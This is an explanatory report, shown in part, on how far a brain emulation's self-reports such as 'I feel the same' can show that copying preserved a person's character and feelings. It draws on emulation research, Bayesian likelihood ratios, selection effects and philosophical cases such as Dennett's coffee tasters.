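# Self-reports of an emulated person as evidence of faithful emulation

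## Brain emulation, and what an emulated person could report

A brain emulation is a computer model that aims to reproduce a particular brain's parts and internal causal workings, not only its outward behaviour. People often call making one "uploading". The original is the biological person whose brain supplies the data. If engineers ever ran an emulation of a human brain and gave it a voice, many people would first ask whether it feels like the original. Its answer would be a self-report, which is what a subject says, or answers on a questionnaire, about their own mental states or traits. Doctors and psychologists rely on self-reports every day, although patients with some conditions sincerely give wrong ones. An emulation's self-report could also be wrong because copying errors might change the person but leave intact both the ability and the inclination to say that nothing has changed.

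No one has emulated a human brain, so any claims about emulated people are inferred from living people, thought experiments and existing digital systems.

### How an emulation would be made

The modern plan for brain emulation goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Engineers would scan one brain in detail and build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the brain did. The most important parts to model are neurons, the cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and synapses, the small junctions through which most of those signals pass.

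*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) surveys the methods available for each stage of brain emulation. In the first stage, while the original is alive, researchers record the activity of neurons and, where possible, switch particular neurons on or off to see how others respond. They use these recordings to set the model's adjustable values, and later as a benchmark that the finished model has to match.

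The next step, after death, is the scan. Technicians chemically preserve the brain, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each section with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces the branches of every neuron, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. This process destroys the brain, so nobody could afterwards ask the original and the emulation the same question. Any comparison would have to rely on what the original left behind and on the memories of people who knew that person.

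A connectome is static, so to simulate brain activity, modellers add rules for how each neuron and synapse changes over time. The simplest common rule treats a neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires on reaching a threshold. More elaborate rules track the flow of charged particles through channels in the cell's membrane. If recordings exist, modellers tune the rules until the model fires as the living tissue did. Otherwise, they have to set the rules' parameters from anatomy alone, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that this leaves much of the model undetermined.

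Finally, the model needs a body, either simulated or robotic. Light, sound and hormones have to reach the model in a form it can use, and a decoder has to turn its activity into movement or language. An emulated person's speech would therefore depend on the decoder as well as on the emulated brain. If the decoder turned garbled activity into coherent sentences, part of every self-report would come from the decoder.

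Sandberg and Bostrom also argue that the builders need not understand the brain as a whole. A sufficiently complete list of its parts and the local rules by which they change would be enough. If they are right, a team could build a talking emulation without knowing which features of the model make a person patient or anxious. The team could not then inspect the model to confirm that the person's patience had survived, and would need other evidence.

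### Simulation, emulation and fidelity

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulation from emulation, though the two words mean much the same in ordinary speech. In their usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, whereas an emulation reproduces the internal causal process that leads to those results, at some suitable level of description.

They also give a stricter version. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the brain at time *t*, and *I* its input. A rule *f* gives the next state, *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), and the output is some function of the state. A model has its own state and its own rule, *F*. The model simulates the brain if, from a nearly matching start and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The relabelling is harmless. A computer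 stores a neuron's voltage as a string of digits, and the digits only need to change as the voltage would have changed.

Zanichelli and colleagues keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model trained on one person's diary. Such a model can pick up the writer's style and opinions well enough to convince a reader. It is still a simulation, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. If someone asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely make up something plausible, while a true emulation would either reach the stored memory trace or report that there was none.

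The example makes emulation look slightly more reliable than it would be, because living people misremember childhood and an accurate emulation would do the same. An honest "I don't know" also proves little by itself. Engineers could train the diary model to decline questions about events missing from its text, and it would do so without searching a memory. The two systems differ in how they produce answers, even when they give the same one. A diary model could easily produce the sentence "I feel like myself", because diaries contain many sentences like it.

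Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish whether a model is an emulation from how faithful it is, which depends on how closely its predictions match a biological reference. For a whole person, Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics correspond to the real person's. These include general human characteristics as well as individual traits, skills and memories. By this standard, if the original had dyslexia, the emulation should too, and one that read easily would be less faithful.

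No emulation would think exactly the same thoughts as the original for long. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even a system of three neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that tiny initial differences grow until two runs have nothing in common. They suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own background noise, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done. People also vary with sleep, illness and mood. A faithful emulation is therefore one whose perception, feeling, memory and character match the original's within a stated tolerance. An altered emulation differs from the original in some mental respect because of errors in scanning or modelling.

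### What exists so far, and what could go wrong

Brain emulation has come about as far as the fruit fly. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, but according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, it had not released the part that joins brain to body. A burst of internet demonstrations followed later that year, after researchers published a map of one male fly's whole brain and nerve cord in Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome*. Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded in September that "we have not uploaded flies". The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives a few decades as the likely wait for a human brain.

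Part of the difficulty, as Mineault explains, is that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons, but not the exact strength of those synapses, the transmission delay or the neurons' electrical properties. One well-known 2024 fly model gave every neuron the same settings and scaled all connections by a single constant. It still reproduced some simple behaviour, but there is little reason to expect the same simplifications to preserve a person's character. Human data are even more limited. Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest human sample mapped at the level of synapses at about one cubic millimetre of cortex, in which proofreaders have fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

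Better data would reduce the guesswork but not end it. Linssen and Koene, both of the Carboncopies Foundation, a group devoted to the technology, assume that human emulation will succeed, but they expect every emulation to be a compromise between accuracy and cost. Three of the errors they describe could alter a person. They do not discuss whether such a person would still talk normally, so that has to be inferred, with more confidence for some errors than for others.

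The first source of error is missed synapses. When researchers reconstructed the brain of a fruit fly larva, manual proofreading suggested that the map had left out some connections. Such omissions may be a small fraction of all connections and still matter when they accumulate. Since neuroscientists commonly hold that the pattern of synapses stores memories, Linssen and Koene argue that omissions could erase or distort them, with an effect like retrograde amnesia, the loss of memories from before an injury. Living patients with retrograde amnesia can often hold an ordinary conversation. People practise speech for hours every day, and it probably relies on many connections that can compensate for one another's loss, while the memory of one afternoon may rely on far fewer. Scattered omissions could therefore erase that memory and leave speech intact.

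A model may also omit some of the brain's chemistry. How a neuron responds depends on neuromodulators, substances such as dopamine that adjust the behaviour of many cells at once, and on long chains of reactions inside the cell. Small chemical differences can affect the mind. Linssen and Koene cite a common variant of the gene COMT, whose protein breaks down dopamine in the front part of the brain; researchers have associated the variant with better working memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, present-day models largely leave out neuromodulation. People who start or stop medicines that act on dopamine or serotonin generally go on speaking in full sentences, even when their drive, mood or appetite for risk shifts. An emulation with slightly wrong dopamine could likewise be listless or reckless and still speak fluently about it. Leaving dopamine out altogether could impair its speech,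 since severe dopamine loss in Parkinson's disease affects speech along with other movement.

Coarse time steps are a fault in how the model is run, so even a perfect scan would not prevent them. A digital computer advances the model in discrete steps, and if these are too long, neurons that should fire at slightly different moments fire together. This false synchrony fades as the steps get shorter, but halving the step typically doubles the computation, so whoever pays for the hardware has a reason to keep it long. The inference that a faulty emulation would still speak fluently is weakest for this fault, because widespread synchrony in a living brain is a seizure, and nobody talks through a severe one. Slight excess synchrony might leave speech intact, since syllables last for tenths of a second and the timing errors would be a fraction of a millisecond. It could still disturb something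 that depends on finer timing, but no one has a human model on which to test this.

Large errors of any of these kinds would ruin speech, so the builders would notice them at once and adjust the model until it talked sensibly. The errors still present when an emulation first met its family would then tend to be those that ordinary conversation does not reveal. Linssen and Koene make the related point that the effects of some brain processes on behaviour could be very hard to detect without specific tests.

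### Four things an emulated person might claim

The emulation of a retired schoolteacher might tell her daughter "I am conscious", "I remember my life", "my character is unchanged" and "I feel the same as before". These claims need different evidence, but a listener who believes one of them will be inclined to believe the rest.

An emulated person who says "I am conscious" is claiming to have some experience, without comparing themselves to the past. An altered emulation could be as conscious as the original was, but bad-tempered where the original was kind. Philosophers have long disputed whether a copy that works exactly like the original could falsely claim to be conscious.

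The claim "I remember my life" consists of thousands of smaller claims, about a street, a wedding or the name of a dog. Outsiders can check many of them against letters, photographs and other people's recollections. Some can be true and others false, as would happen if the emulation missed some synapses. As in the diary example, the weakness is that a plausible answer about an unrecorded event can be mistaken for a memory.

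When the teacher says "My character is unchanged", she compares her lasting dispositions in two periods of her life, such as how quickly she loses patience, how much she gives away, and whether she keeps a promise when it becomes inconvenient. Others have watched these for years, so her daughter has evidence too and may judge better than she does. A change in character may also have causes other than faulty copying. Linssen and Koene expect personality, needs, desires and goals to shift merely because someone has left a biological body, so they favour a first round of tests directly after the upload. A year later, even a faithful emulation might truthfully say that her character had changed.

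"I feel the same as before" also compares two times, but it compares how things feel from the inside. It is a form of the sameness report, "I feel like the person I was before". The daughter cannot check it by watching, and the earlier feeling survives only in memory, which the copying may have altered. This claim and the claim about character can each be true without the other. The teacher might have become short-tempered and still feel entirely herself, or she might have kept every trait and feel strange all day because her simulated body is never hungry.

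From here on, this report deals mainly with the emulated person's claims that their character is unchanged and that they feel the same. These are the claims that relatives, doctors and the emulated person would be most likely to accept as proof that the copying had worked, but how much they prove is open to question.

A separate question is whether even a perfect copy would be numerically the same person, as the retired teacher is the same human being as the girl who once learned to read. Two copies of a novel can match on every page and still be two books. If a company ran two perfect emulations from one scan of the teacher, each would say, with equal sincerity, "I am her." If both were numerically identical to her, they would be numerically identical to each other, but there are two of them. So at least one of the statements is false, although nothing either emulation says, remembers or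 feels shows which. A single emulation's report would not settle the question either, because a perfect copy would say the same words whether or not it was numerically the same person. Linssen and Koene leave the debate about personal identity outside their scope, and Zanichelli and colleagues do not address consciousness or the preservation of personality. Whatever the answer about identity, evidence can bear on whether an emulation resembles the original in character and feeling.

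## How much the statement "I feel the same" can show

When the retired teacher's emulation tells her daughter that she feels the same as before, the daughter has to decide how much more confident this should make her that the copying worked. There is a short argument that it should make her only slightly more confident. The argument does not accuse the emulation of lying or assume that computers are incapable of feeling. It has five steps:

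1. The emulated mechanisms produce the report.
2. The copying errors that worry the daughter may lie in those same mechanisms.
3. Damage to the mechanisms by which people monitor themselves often leaves them saying that nothing has changed.
4. An altered emulation is therefore nearly as likely as a faithful one to say that it feels the same.
5. Hearing it say so therefore shifts the odds only a little.

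### The steps one by one

By definition, an emulation's mechanisms produce its reports. The teacher's words begin as activity in model neurons, and her original brain, which has been sliced and photographed, cannot correct them. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a procedure that secretly replaces the neurons of the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, one at a time, with digital equivalents. The digital twin has causal chains equivalent to those that lead Tononi to make statements about himself, so it makes the same statements. Shanahan's twin is an exact copy, but an inexact copy's statements would also come from whatever causal chains the copying left in place, including faulty ones.

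The second step is only that the errors *may* lie there. To answer her daughter, the teacher needs some access to how she feels now, some memory of how she used to feel, and a way of comparing the two. Many errors would affect none of these. If the simulated body had a clumsy left hand, she would drop a cup and remark on it, and her remark would be good evidence about the hand. Other errors could affect the comparison itself. Missed synapses might weaken her memory of how she used to feel, and missing neuromodulation might flatten her moods and also change how she judges them. She might then say she feels the same even though her feelings have changed.

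The argument depends mostly on the claim that damaged self-monitoring often yields "nothing has changed", which needs empirical support. The claim is plausible because a failed comparison may register no difference, just as a smoke alarm with a flat battery stays silent during a fire. The relevant clinical findings concern confabulation, anosognosia and personality changes that patients do not notice, and each has its own section below. All of them come from people with brain injury or disease, so applying them to scanning errors is an argument by analogy. Some disturbances of self-monitoring have the opposite effect. People with depersonalisation feel unreal or detached from themselves, often while their memory and character are intact.

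The fourth step needs more than the second and third because it depends on how many altered emulations have damaged self-monitoring. It also depends on how often the others would say they feel the same, since a person whose self-monitoring works can still miss a small change.

### A worked example

The standard way to measure the strength of a piece of evidence is the likelihood ratio. This is how probable the evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Here the claim is that the emulation is faithful:

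likelihood ratio = *P*(report | faithful) / *P*(report | altered)

A likelihood ratio of 1 means the report is not evidence either way, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the stronger the evidence. The listener converts her starting probability into odds, multiplies them by the ratio, and converts the result back into a probability.

Suppose that before hearing anything the daughter thinks it as likely as not that the copying worked, so her prior probability is 0.5. Suppose also that 95% of faithful emulations and 80% of altered ones would say "I feel the same", and that the rest would say "I feel different". These figures are purely illustrative. How anyone might measure real error rates is the subject of a later section. With 200 emulations, half of them faithful, the answers would fall out like this:

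| | "I feel the same" | "I feel different" | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Altered | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Share that are faithful | 54% | 20% | 50% |

The likelihood ratio for "I feel the same" is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. The daughter's odds rise from 1:1 to about 1.19:1, and her probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.54.

A faithful emulation would not always say that it feels the same, because it would sometimes feel unlike itself, as its original did on a bad morning. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI imitations of particular people, cites an experiment in which participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and did not fully match their own earlier answers. The paper concludes that a person's own consistency limits how closely any copy can match them.

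A critic should question the 80% figure. It could arise if half of all altered emulations had damaged self-monitoring and 95% of those said "same", while the other half had working self-monitoring but noticed the alteration only 35% of the time. If working self-monitoring caught 90% of alterations instead, only about 53% of altered emulations would say "same", and the daughter's probability would rise to 0.64. That would be useful evidence, though still far from proof. The disagreement is therefore about how often copying errors leave self-monitoring intact, and how large a change has to be before a person with working self-monitoring notices it.

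The prior also matters. If the daughter started at 0.9 because the company had a good record with other people, her mother's report would raise that to about 0.91. She would be right to feel confident, but nearly all of her confidence would come from the company's record.

### Why "I feel different" tells her more

If the teacher says that she feels different, the likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.20, or one quarter, and the daughter's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.20. Most emulations of either kind say "same", so that report is only weak evidence. Only 25 of the 200 emulations in the table say "different", and 20 of those are altered. On these figures, it would take about eight independent reports of "same" to cancel one report of "different".

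The imbalance does not depend on the particular numbers. Before the daughter hears an answer, the average of her possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely each answer is, must equal her current one. Here, 0.875 × 0.54 + 0.125 × 0.20 is about 0.5. So if one answer is very likely, it can change her probability only slightly, and the unlikely answer must change it much more in the other direction.

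"Different" can also be a false alarm. Linssen and Koene expect personality and desires to shift simply because someone has left a biological body, so faithful emulations might often feel different. Suppose that 40% of all emulations, faithful or altered, said "different" because of the new body, while the others answered as before. Then 43% of faithful emulations and 52% of altered ones would say "different", and that answer would lower the daughter's probability that the emulation is faithful only to 0.45. "Same" would be as strong evidence as before, because the new body would remove the same proportion of "same" answers from both groups.

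The daughter can recover some of the lost information by asking what feels different. Any emulation without a simulated stomach might say "I am never hungry." She should take "I don't much mind whether you visit" more seriously, because the missing stomach is less likely to explain it.

### Asking again, and asking ten copies

Ten reports of "same" can be combined by multiplying the ratio of 1.19 by itself ten times only if each answer is independent of the others once it is settled whether the emulation is faithful. The result would be about 5.6, which would raise the daughter's probability from 0.5 to 0.85. But the teacher's answers would not be independent, because a fixed fault in her self-monitoring that made her say "same" on Monday would make her say it again on Tuesday. If she always repeats her first answer, the nine further reports add nothing and the daughter's probability stays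 at 0.54.

Linssen and Koene distinguish the reliability of a psychological test, meaning that it gives consistent results whoever administers it and whenever, from its validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Asking someone again whether she feels the same checks reliability. Test designers can also include questions that catch careless, exaggerated or defensive answers, but these work by finding inconsistencies, and someone who is sincerely mistaken about herself may answer consistently.

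Ten emulations made from one scan share its errors. If the scan missed the synapses that held a memory, all ten lack the memory, and their different experiences afterwards would not restore those synapses. Ten witnesses normally count for more than one because they stood in different places and are unlikely to make the same mistake, but these ten emulations would all get the same mistake from the scan.

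Copies are more useful when they differ in ways that might matter. Linssen and Koene suggest comparing versions run with, for example, a different time step or numerical precision. If the teacher said she felt the same at one time step and peculiar at a shorter one, her family would learn that the settings affected her answer, and they should believe the more accurate run. Another team could also retrace the neurons from the original images using different software. It would make some different mistakes, so its emulation's answer would be partly independent, but both emulations would rely on the same scan, which was destructive and could not be repeated.

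### What the original already believed

An emulation would inherit a person's opinions along with their memories, including their opinions about emulation. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work in biostasis, the preservation of people after legal death in the hope of reviving them later. One respondent remarked that "Identity is as identity does" and explained that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about surviving this way would, by definition, still express enthusiasm. The respondent added that someone with philosophical reservations would probably express unhappiness on learning what they were running on, unless they had made their peace with the idea beforehand.

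If this is right, an enthusiast's glowing report shows at most that the enthusiasm survived. It may not even show that the rest of the person did, since an opinion someone has defended for years would probably survive moderate damage. Suppose that 60% of emulated enthusiasts would say "I feel the same" out of conviction, however they felt, and that the others answered as in the table. Then 98% of the faithful ones and 92% of the altered ones would say it, and hearing it would raise the daughter's probability only to about 0.52. "I feel different" would still count as much as before and lower her probability to 0.20, because an enthusiast would be saying it against their own inclination.

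The first emulated people would probably be enthusiasts, since anyone who thought the scan would simply kill them would have little reason to volunteer. The survey by McKenzie and colleagues probably has a similar selection effect. Of its 22 respondents, 16 at least leaned towards the view that emulation could be a genuine revival with continuity of experience, and five leaned against it or rejected it. McKenzie and colleagues recruited through conference speakers and their networks, and they warn that people who work in the field are likely to be more optimistic than outsiders.

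The emulation of a doubter would present the opposite problem, and its answer might depend on what it had been told. Shanahan imagines a digital Tononi who does not know that his brain has been replaced. He notices nothing odd about himself and still argues, as the original did, that a digital simulation of a brain could not be conscious. Seeing a scan of his own head would put him in an uncomfortable position, though Shanahan expects him to give up the theory before he doubts his own consciousness. The scan does not change how accurate the copy is, but it could change his answer about how he feels. Anyone collecting such reports should therefore note what the emulation knew when it gave them.

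Anyone evaluating the statement "I feel the same" should also know what the original thought of emulation. If a teacher had dreaded emulation all her life and her emulation was delighted with it from the first minute, the delight would be a reason for concern. It might be relief at having survived, or a sign that her temperament had changed. Her daughter could raise this question only with a record of her mother's attitude from before the scan.

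### Keeping the models that give the right answer

So far the daughter has been hearing from an emulation that nobody chose for its answer, but developers might well choose one that way. In *From Structure to Self*, Koene (2025) holds that success in medical uses would require demonstrating both cognitive capabilities and the preservation of a subjective sense of self. He also lists the discarding of imperfect emulations during model selection among the ethical problems. If developers relied on the emulations' own reports to show that the sense of self was preserved, they would keep only the models that said they felt fine.

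Suppose a company discards every emulation that says "different". Of the 200 emulations in the table, 175 remain, and 54% of those are faithful, which is a slight improvement. But the daughter can learn nothing further from her mother's report, because every emulation the company releases would say the same thing. If she starts from the share of released emulations that are faithful and then raises her estimate on hearing "I feel the same", she counts the same evidence twice.

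Adjusting the models that say "different" is worse than discarding them. Suppose engineers change the settings of those 25 models until they say "same". If the changes affect only what the models say, all 200 now report feeling the same, but at most 100 are faithful. There may be fewer, because the adjustments may have damaged the five faithful models that were merely having a bad day. The 20 correct warnings are gone, and the reports no longer help distinguish faithful models from altered ones. The reports would be identical if the changes had repaired the altered models.

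This could happen without any wish to deceive. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that recordings of brain activity are often not enough to determine a model's settings uniquely. Engineers would then have many versions that fitted the recordings about equally well, and they might naturally prefer the one that seemed happiest. Linssen and Koene warn against treating a test of fidelity as a score to improve. If the teacher was mildly anxious for sixty years, a version of her that reports perfect calm is a worse copy than one that reports mild anxiety.

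Modellers already have a partial remedy, which is to test a model on data they held back while fitting it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this for recordings of neural activity. A company could similarly finish all its adjustments before asking an emulation whether it feels the same, then publish how many versions it asked and what each one answered. If the teacher's family knew that her emulation was the first and only version asked, they could give her answer its full weight, though that weight is modest.

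### The case for believing her

People ordinarily believe what others say about their own feelings unless they have a reason not to, and daily life depends on this. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) recounts a similar thought from Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research. A simulation that was functionally equivalent to a brain would claim to be conscious, and Minsky asked why anyone should think it was deliberately lying. A defender of the teacher could add that the argument against her would also discredit reports that people normally accept. A living patient coming round from an anaesthetic also reports on herself with mechanisms that may be damaged, yet people believe her without calculating a likelihood ratio.

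Minsky's question is a good answer to someone who suspects a lie, but the teacher may be sincere and wrong. It also assumes functional equivalence, which is what the daughter is trying to establish. The comparison with the patient is harder to dismiss. The two cases differ mainly in the prior probability that the person is unchanged. Patients seldom wake from an anaesthetic with a new character, so the family is almost certain before the patient speaks, and her report adds little. If engineers had made a thousand emulations and confirmed by other means that nearly all were faithful, it would be just as sensible to take the teacher at her word, but there would be no such record for the first emulated person.

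A better defence is that the teacher can say much more than one sentence, and her family can check the details. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) proposes that the original question the copy by text, so that the unfamiliar hardware does not prejudice her. The questions would cover personal preferences, secrets such as passwords, and recent dreams. In another version, a third party asks both the same questions and compares their answers. The original could not take part after a destructive scan, but she could write and seal her answers beforehand.

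Several matches on such details can be strong evidence. Suppose a faithful emulation would match the sealed answer to a question 90% of the time and an altered one 60% of the time. Each match then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Ten matches on unrelated questions give a ratio of about 58, which would raise the daughter's probability that the emulation is faithful from 0.5 to 0.98. The evidence is strong because someone else holds the answers, while nobody else holds an answer to check "I feel the same" against. But the test would catch only some errors. An emulation with missing synapses might fail on the passwords and dreams. One with slightly wrong dopamine might remember every password but have lost all patience with the grandchildren, and it would match the sealed answers about as often as a faithful one. The daughter would do better to include questions about what her mother enjoys, fears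 and cannot stand, although people's answers to those vary more from week to week.

The last point in the teacher's favour is that large copying errors would ruin her speech, and she can speak. This could matter a great deal in the early years of the technology. Suppose that of 100 attempts, 10 produce a faithful emulation, 20 produce an altered one that talks normally, and 70 produce a model so damaged that it has only a 1% chance of producing a sensible sentence. If an emulation says clearly that it feels the same, the probability that it is faithful rises from 0.10 to about 0.36, a far larger shift than in the first example. But nearly all of that rise comes from its ability to speak, since a coherent remark about the weather would have raised the probability to about 0.33. Once engineers can reliably build emulations that talk, the ability to speak will no longer help to show that an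 emulation is faithful.

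## How people judge whether they have changed

When the teacher's emulation says "I feel the same", she is reporting the result of comparing her present state with a stored record of her past one. Copying errors could alter her present state, the record, the process that compares them, or the spoken output, and the effect on her answer depends on which of these they alter.

### What an error in each part would do

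Suppose a single number could score a feeling, such as how much pleasure she takes in a visit from her grandchildren. Let *p* be the score the original would have today, and *m* the score in her memory of earlier visits. Copying adds an error *a* to the present state and an error *b* to what she recalls. She says "same" if the gap is smaller than some threshold *t*:

|(*p* + *a*) − (*m* + *b*)| < *t*

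The formula shows where each error enters, although real feelings are not single numbers. If the original's pleasure has not changed, *p* equals *m*.

If only the present state is wrong, the gap is *a*. For example, when the grandchildren arrive, she feels flat but remembers having been delighted. If the gap exceeds the threshold, she correctly says that something has changed. People who trust an emulation's self-reports probably have this case in mind.

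If her feelings are faithful and only the record of her past feelings is wrong, she may say that her feelings have changed. If the record is missing, she has nothing to compare her present feelings with. She might admit that, or she might infer how she must have felt from what she knows about herself ("I have always adored those children") and mistake the inference for a memory.

An error in the comparison would make the threshold *t* either too large, so that she misses even a serious loss of feeling, or too small, so that an ordinary dull afternoon seems like a change in her. The comparison sometimes goes wrong in healthy people too. In déjà vu, a place they have never visited feels familiar, so a sense of matching can arise without a matching memory.

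Finally, the spoken report may be wrong even if the first three parts work. Engineers might have tuned the speech decoder on recordings of the teacher's telephone calls, in which she told everyone that she was the same as ever. The decoder could then tend to produce that phrase whatever the model brain was doing.

The troublesome case combines two errors, *a* and *b*. If they are equal, they cancel, and the gap is zero however large the errors are. Similarly, a tailor whose tape has stretched can correctly find that an old piece of cloth matches a new one, but he cannot tell from this that both measurements are wrong.

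An emulation is likely to distort a feeling and the memory of it equally when the same circuits produce the feeling and later reconstruct it. Scattered missing synapses would probably damage some memories and spare others, leaving mismatches for the emulated person to notice. An error throughout the model, such as a missing neuromodulator, could distort the feeling and the memory in the same way. So she may be least able to notice uniform errors, provided they are small enough to leave her speech intact.

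### A shifted sense of colour

Suppose the teacher's front door is sage green, and her original brain responded to it with 40 on an internal hue scale where turquoise is 50. A modelling error now adds 10 to every response in the emulation's colour circuits, so the door produces 50. When she recalls the door, the stored trace reactivates the same circuits, so the memory also produces 50 instead of 40. Her memory matches what she sees, and she says the door looks exactly as it always did.

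An old photograph would not help her notice the change, because she would see the photograph through the shifted circuits too. She would still match the door to the correct paint sample, since the error raises her responses to both equally. Her daughter could watch her choose curtains and see no mistake. A fault that made two colours look the same would be easier to catch, because she would confuse wools she used to sort.

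The error no longer cancels if some record bypasses the altered circuits. She might remember in words that she bought sage green paint. If the shift had not affected the links between her colour responses and colour names, she would look at the door, think "turquoise", and be puzzled. Or, before the scan, the original might have adjusted a lamp until its light looked pure yellow, with no trace of red or green, while a technician wrote down the wavelength. If the emulation chose a different wavelength, comparing the two would reveal the shift. This test works only if her sense of what counts as pure yellow has not moved by the same amount.

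Brain damage gives mixed evidence on how far seeing and remembering colours rely on the same circuits. *Quining Qualia* (Dennett, 1988) collects several case reports. One woman woke one morning in 1977 to find that colours looked drained and untrue, and she had to ask her husband what to wear. Her sense of how colours ought to look must have survived well enough to contradict what she saw. Another patient could sort colours but could not name the ones he was shown, and was unaware of any deficit. The paper also quotes the neurologist Meadows, who observed that some patients complain of poor colour vision while others have no complaint but do strikingly badly on tests. These are single patients with damage in particular places. A uniform modelling error in an emulation might change perception and memory more equally than a stroke does, which would make the change harder for the emulated person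 to notice.

### Has the taste changed, or the taster?

Dennett is interested in qualia, philosophers' word for the ways things seem to us, such as how milk tastes or how a sunset looks. He tells a story about two coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job is to keep the flavour of Maxwell House constant. Both loved the coffee when they joined, and neither likes it now. Chase says it tastes the same as ever, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer enjoys that taste. Sanborn says his standards are the same, but something has gone wrong with his taste buds or the machinery behind them, so the coffee no longer tastes as it did.

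Either man could be wrong. The taste may have changed for Chase so gradually that he didn't notice, and his supposed sophistication may be an illusion. Sanborn's standards may have risen without his noticing, so that he misremembers how good the coffee was. Dennett compares this to revisiting a childhood classroom and finding the desks tiny. The adult remembers the desks' size relative to what seemed large to him as a child, and his sense of what is large changed as he grew. Each man might also be partly right, if both the taste and his judgement changed.

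Dennett imagines surgeons who tamper with someone's colour vision overnight. They could invert the signals coming from the eye, or they could instead invert the links through which the brain compares today's colours with remembered ones. Either way, the patient wakes to find that grass looks red, and he cannot tell from the experience which operation he has had. He knows that the relation between his present and remembered colours has changed. Chase likewise knows that he used to enjoy the coffee and now does not. According to Dennett, anything more specific that Chase says about what stayed constant is a guess until someone tests him.

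Tests could help. If Chase cannot recognise the same coffee twice in a blind tasting a few minutes apart, no one should believe him when he compares today's taste with that of six years ago. If he does very well and knows a lot about coffee, his claim to sophistication is more credible. Physiologists might find a fault early in the pathway from Sanborn's tongue, which would support his story. But Dennett argues that such tests can only separate the extremes. When both the taste and the standard have shifted a little, behaviour and introspection show only the combined effect.

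Dennett draws the radical conclusion that there are no qualia as philosophers have traditionally conceived them. Many philosophers resist this and hold that the coffee either tastes the same to Chase or does not, whether or not anyone can find out. They reply, first, that something can be true even if nobody can find evidence for it. A certain lake held a definite number of fish at dawn a thousand years ago, though nobody will ever know that number. Dennett does rely on something like the opposite principle when he describes his thought experiments as strengthening the "verificationist" case. Verificationism is roughly the view that a claim is empty if no evidence could bear on it.

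Another reply is that Chase at least knows how the coffee tastes to him now. Dennett answers that this knowledge is empty if it implies nothing about whether his situation is the one he describes or the one Sanborn describes. Even if we reject Dennett's answer, the reply does little for the emulated teacher, because "I feel the same" compares the present with the past, and perfect knowledge of the present alone cannot support that comparison.

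Some also insist that there must be a right answer in principle. Dennett disagrees, and compares the case to that of people who wear spectacles that turn the visual image upside down. They adapt very well after several days, and he thinks it would be naive to ask whether they have turned their visual field back over or adjusted everything else to suit an inverted one. The comparison is persuasive where adaptation is complete and behaviour is unchanged, but less so for Chase, who no longer enjoys the coffee. Something must have brought that about, and a physiologist could reasonably look for the cause, even if the word "taste" proves too vague to settle how to describe the change.

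The dispute matters less to the teacher's daughter than it seems to, because both sides can accept that introspection alone does not reveal which part has changed. If Dennett is right, there is nothing more to how the grandchildren's visits feel to her mother than her full pattern of reactions and the mechanisms behind it, and outsiders can study those. If his opponents are right, there may be some fact that no outsider can check, but the emulation cannot check it by introspection either.

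### The yellowing lens

Ageing eyes are a real example of unnoticed change. The lens of the human eye yellows over decades and lets through less and less blue light. Most people don't notice, because the visual system keeps recalibrating what counts as white. Without this recalibration, white paper would look yellow to an older person.

Many of them later develop cataracts, in which the lens clouds and often turns yellow or brown. The surgeon replaces it with a clear artificial lens, usually in one eye at a time. Patients who cover each eye in turn are often surprised that a sheet of paper looks white or faintly blue through the treated eye and dingy yellow through the other. They had seen white things with that yellow tint for years and would have sincerely said they looked white.

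The second eye is a far better reference than a memory because it shows the old view at the same moment as the new one. Signals from both eyes also pass through the same brain, so any peculiarity of the brain affects both views and cancels out when the two are compared. The remaining difference must come from the eyes. The emulation with shifted colours has its fault in the shared circuits, so the same comparison would cancel out the fault it needs to detect.

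Patients can often also notice the difference without a second eye. Just after surgery the world may look too blue, because the brain is still correcting for the old yellow lens. When researchers asked patients to adjust a light until it looked colourless, the setting jumped after the operation and then drifted back over the following months. A sudden change is therefore easier to notice than a slow one, and copying would be sudden. This makes the teacher's report better evidence, but only about errors that leave her old standards in place. Surgery replaces the lens without changing the brain's record of what white looked like, whereas a modelling error might change both how she perceives things and the memory she compares them with.

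### Believed change and measured change

Personality is closer than colour to what a family cares about. Psychologists have compared the personality changes people believe they have seen in themselves with the changes in their questionnaire scores. Most of this work uses the Big Five, a standard set of broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (the tendency to anxiety and low mood) and openness to experience.

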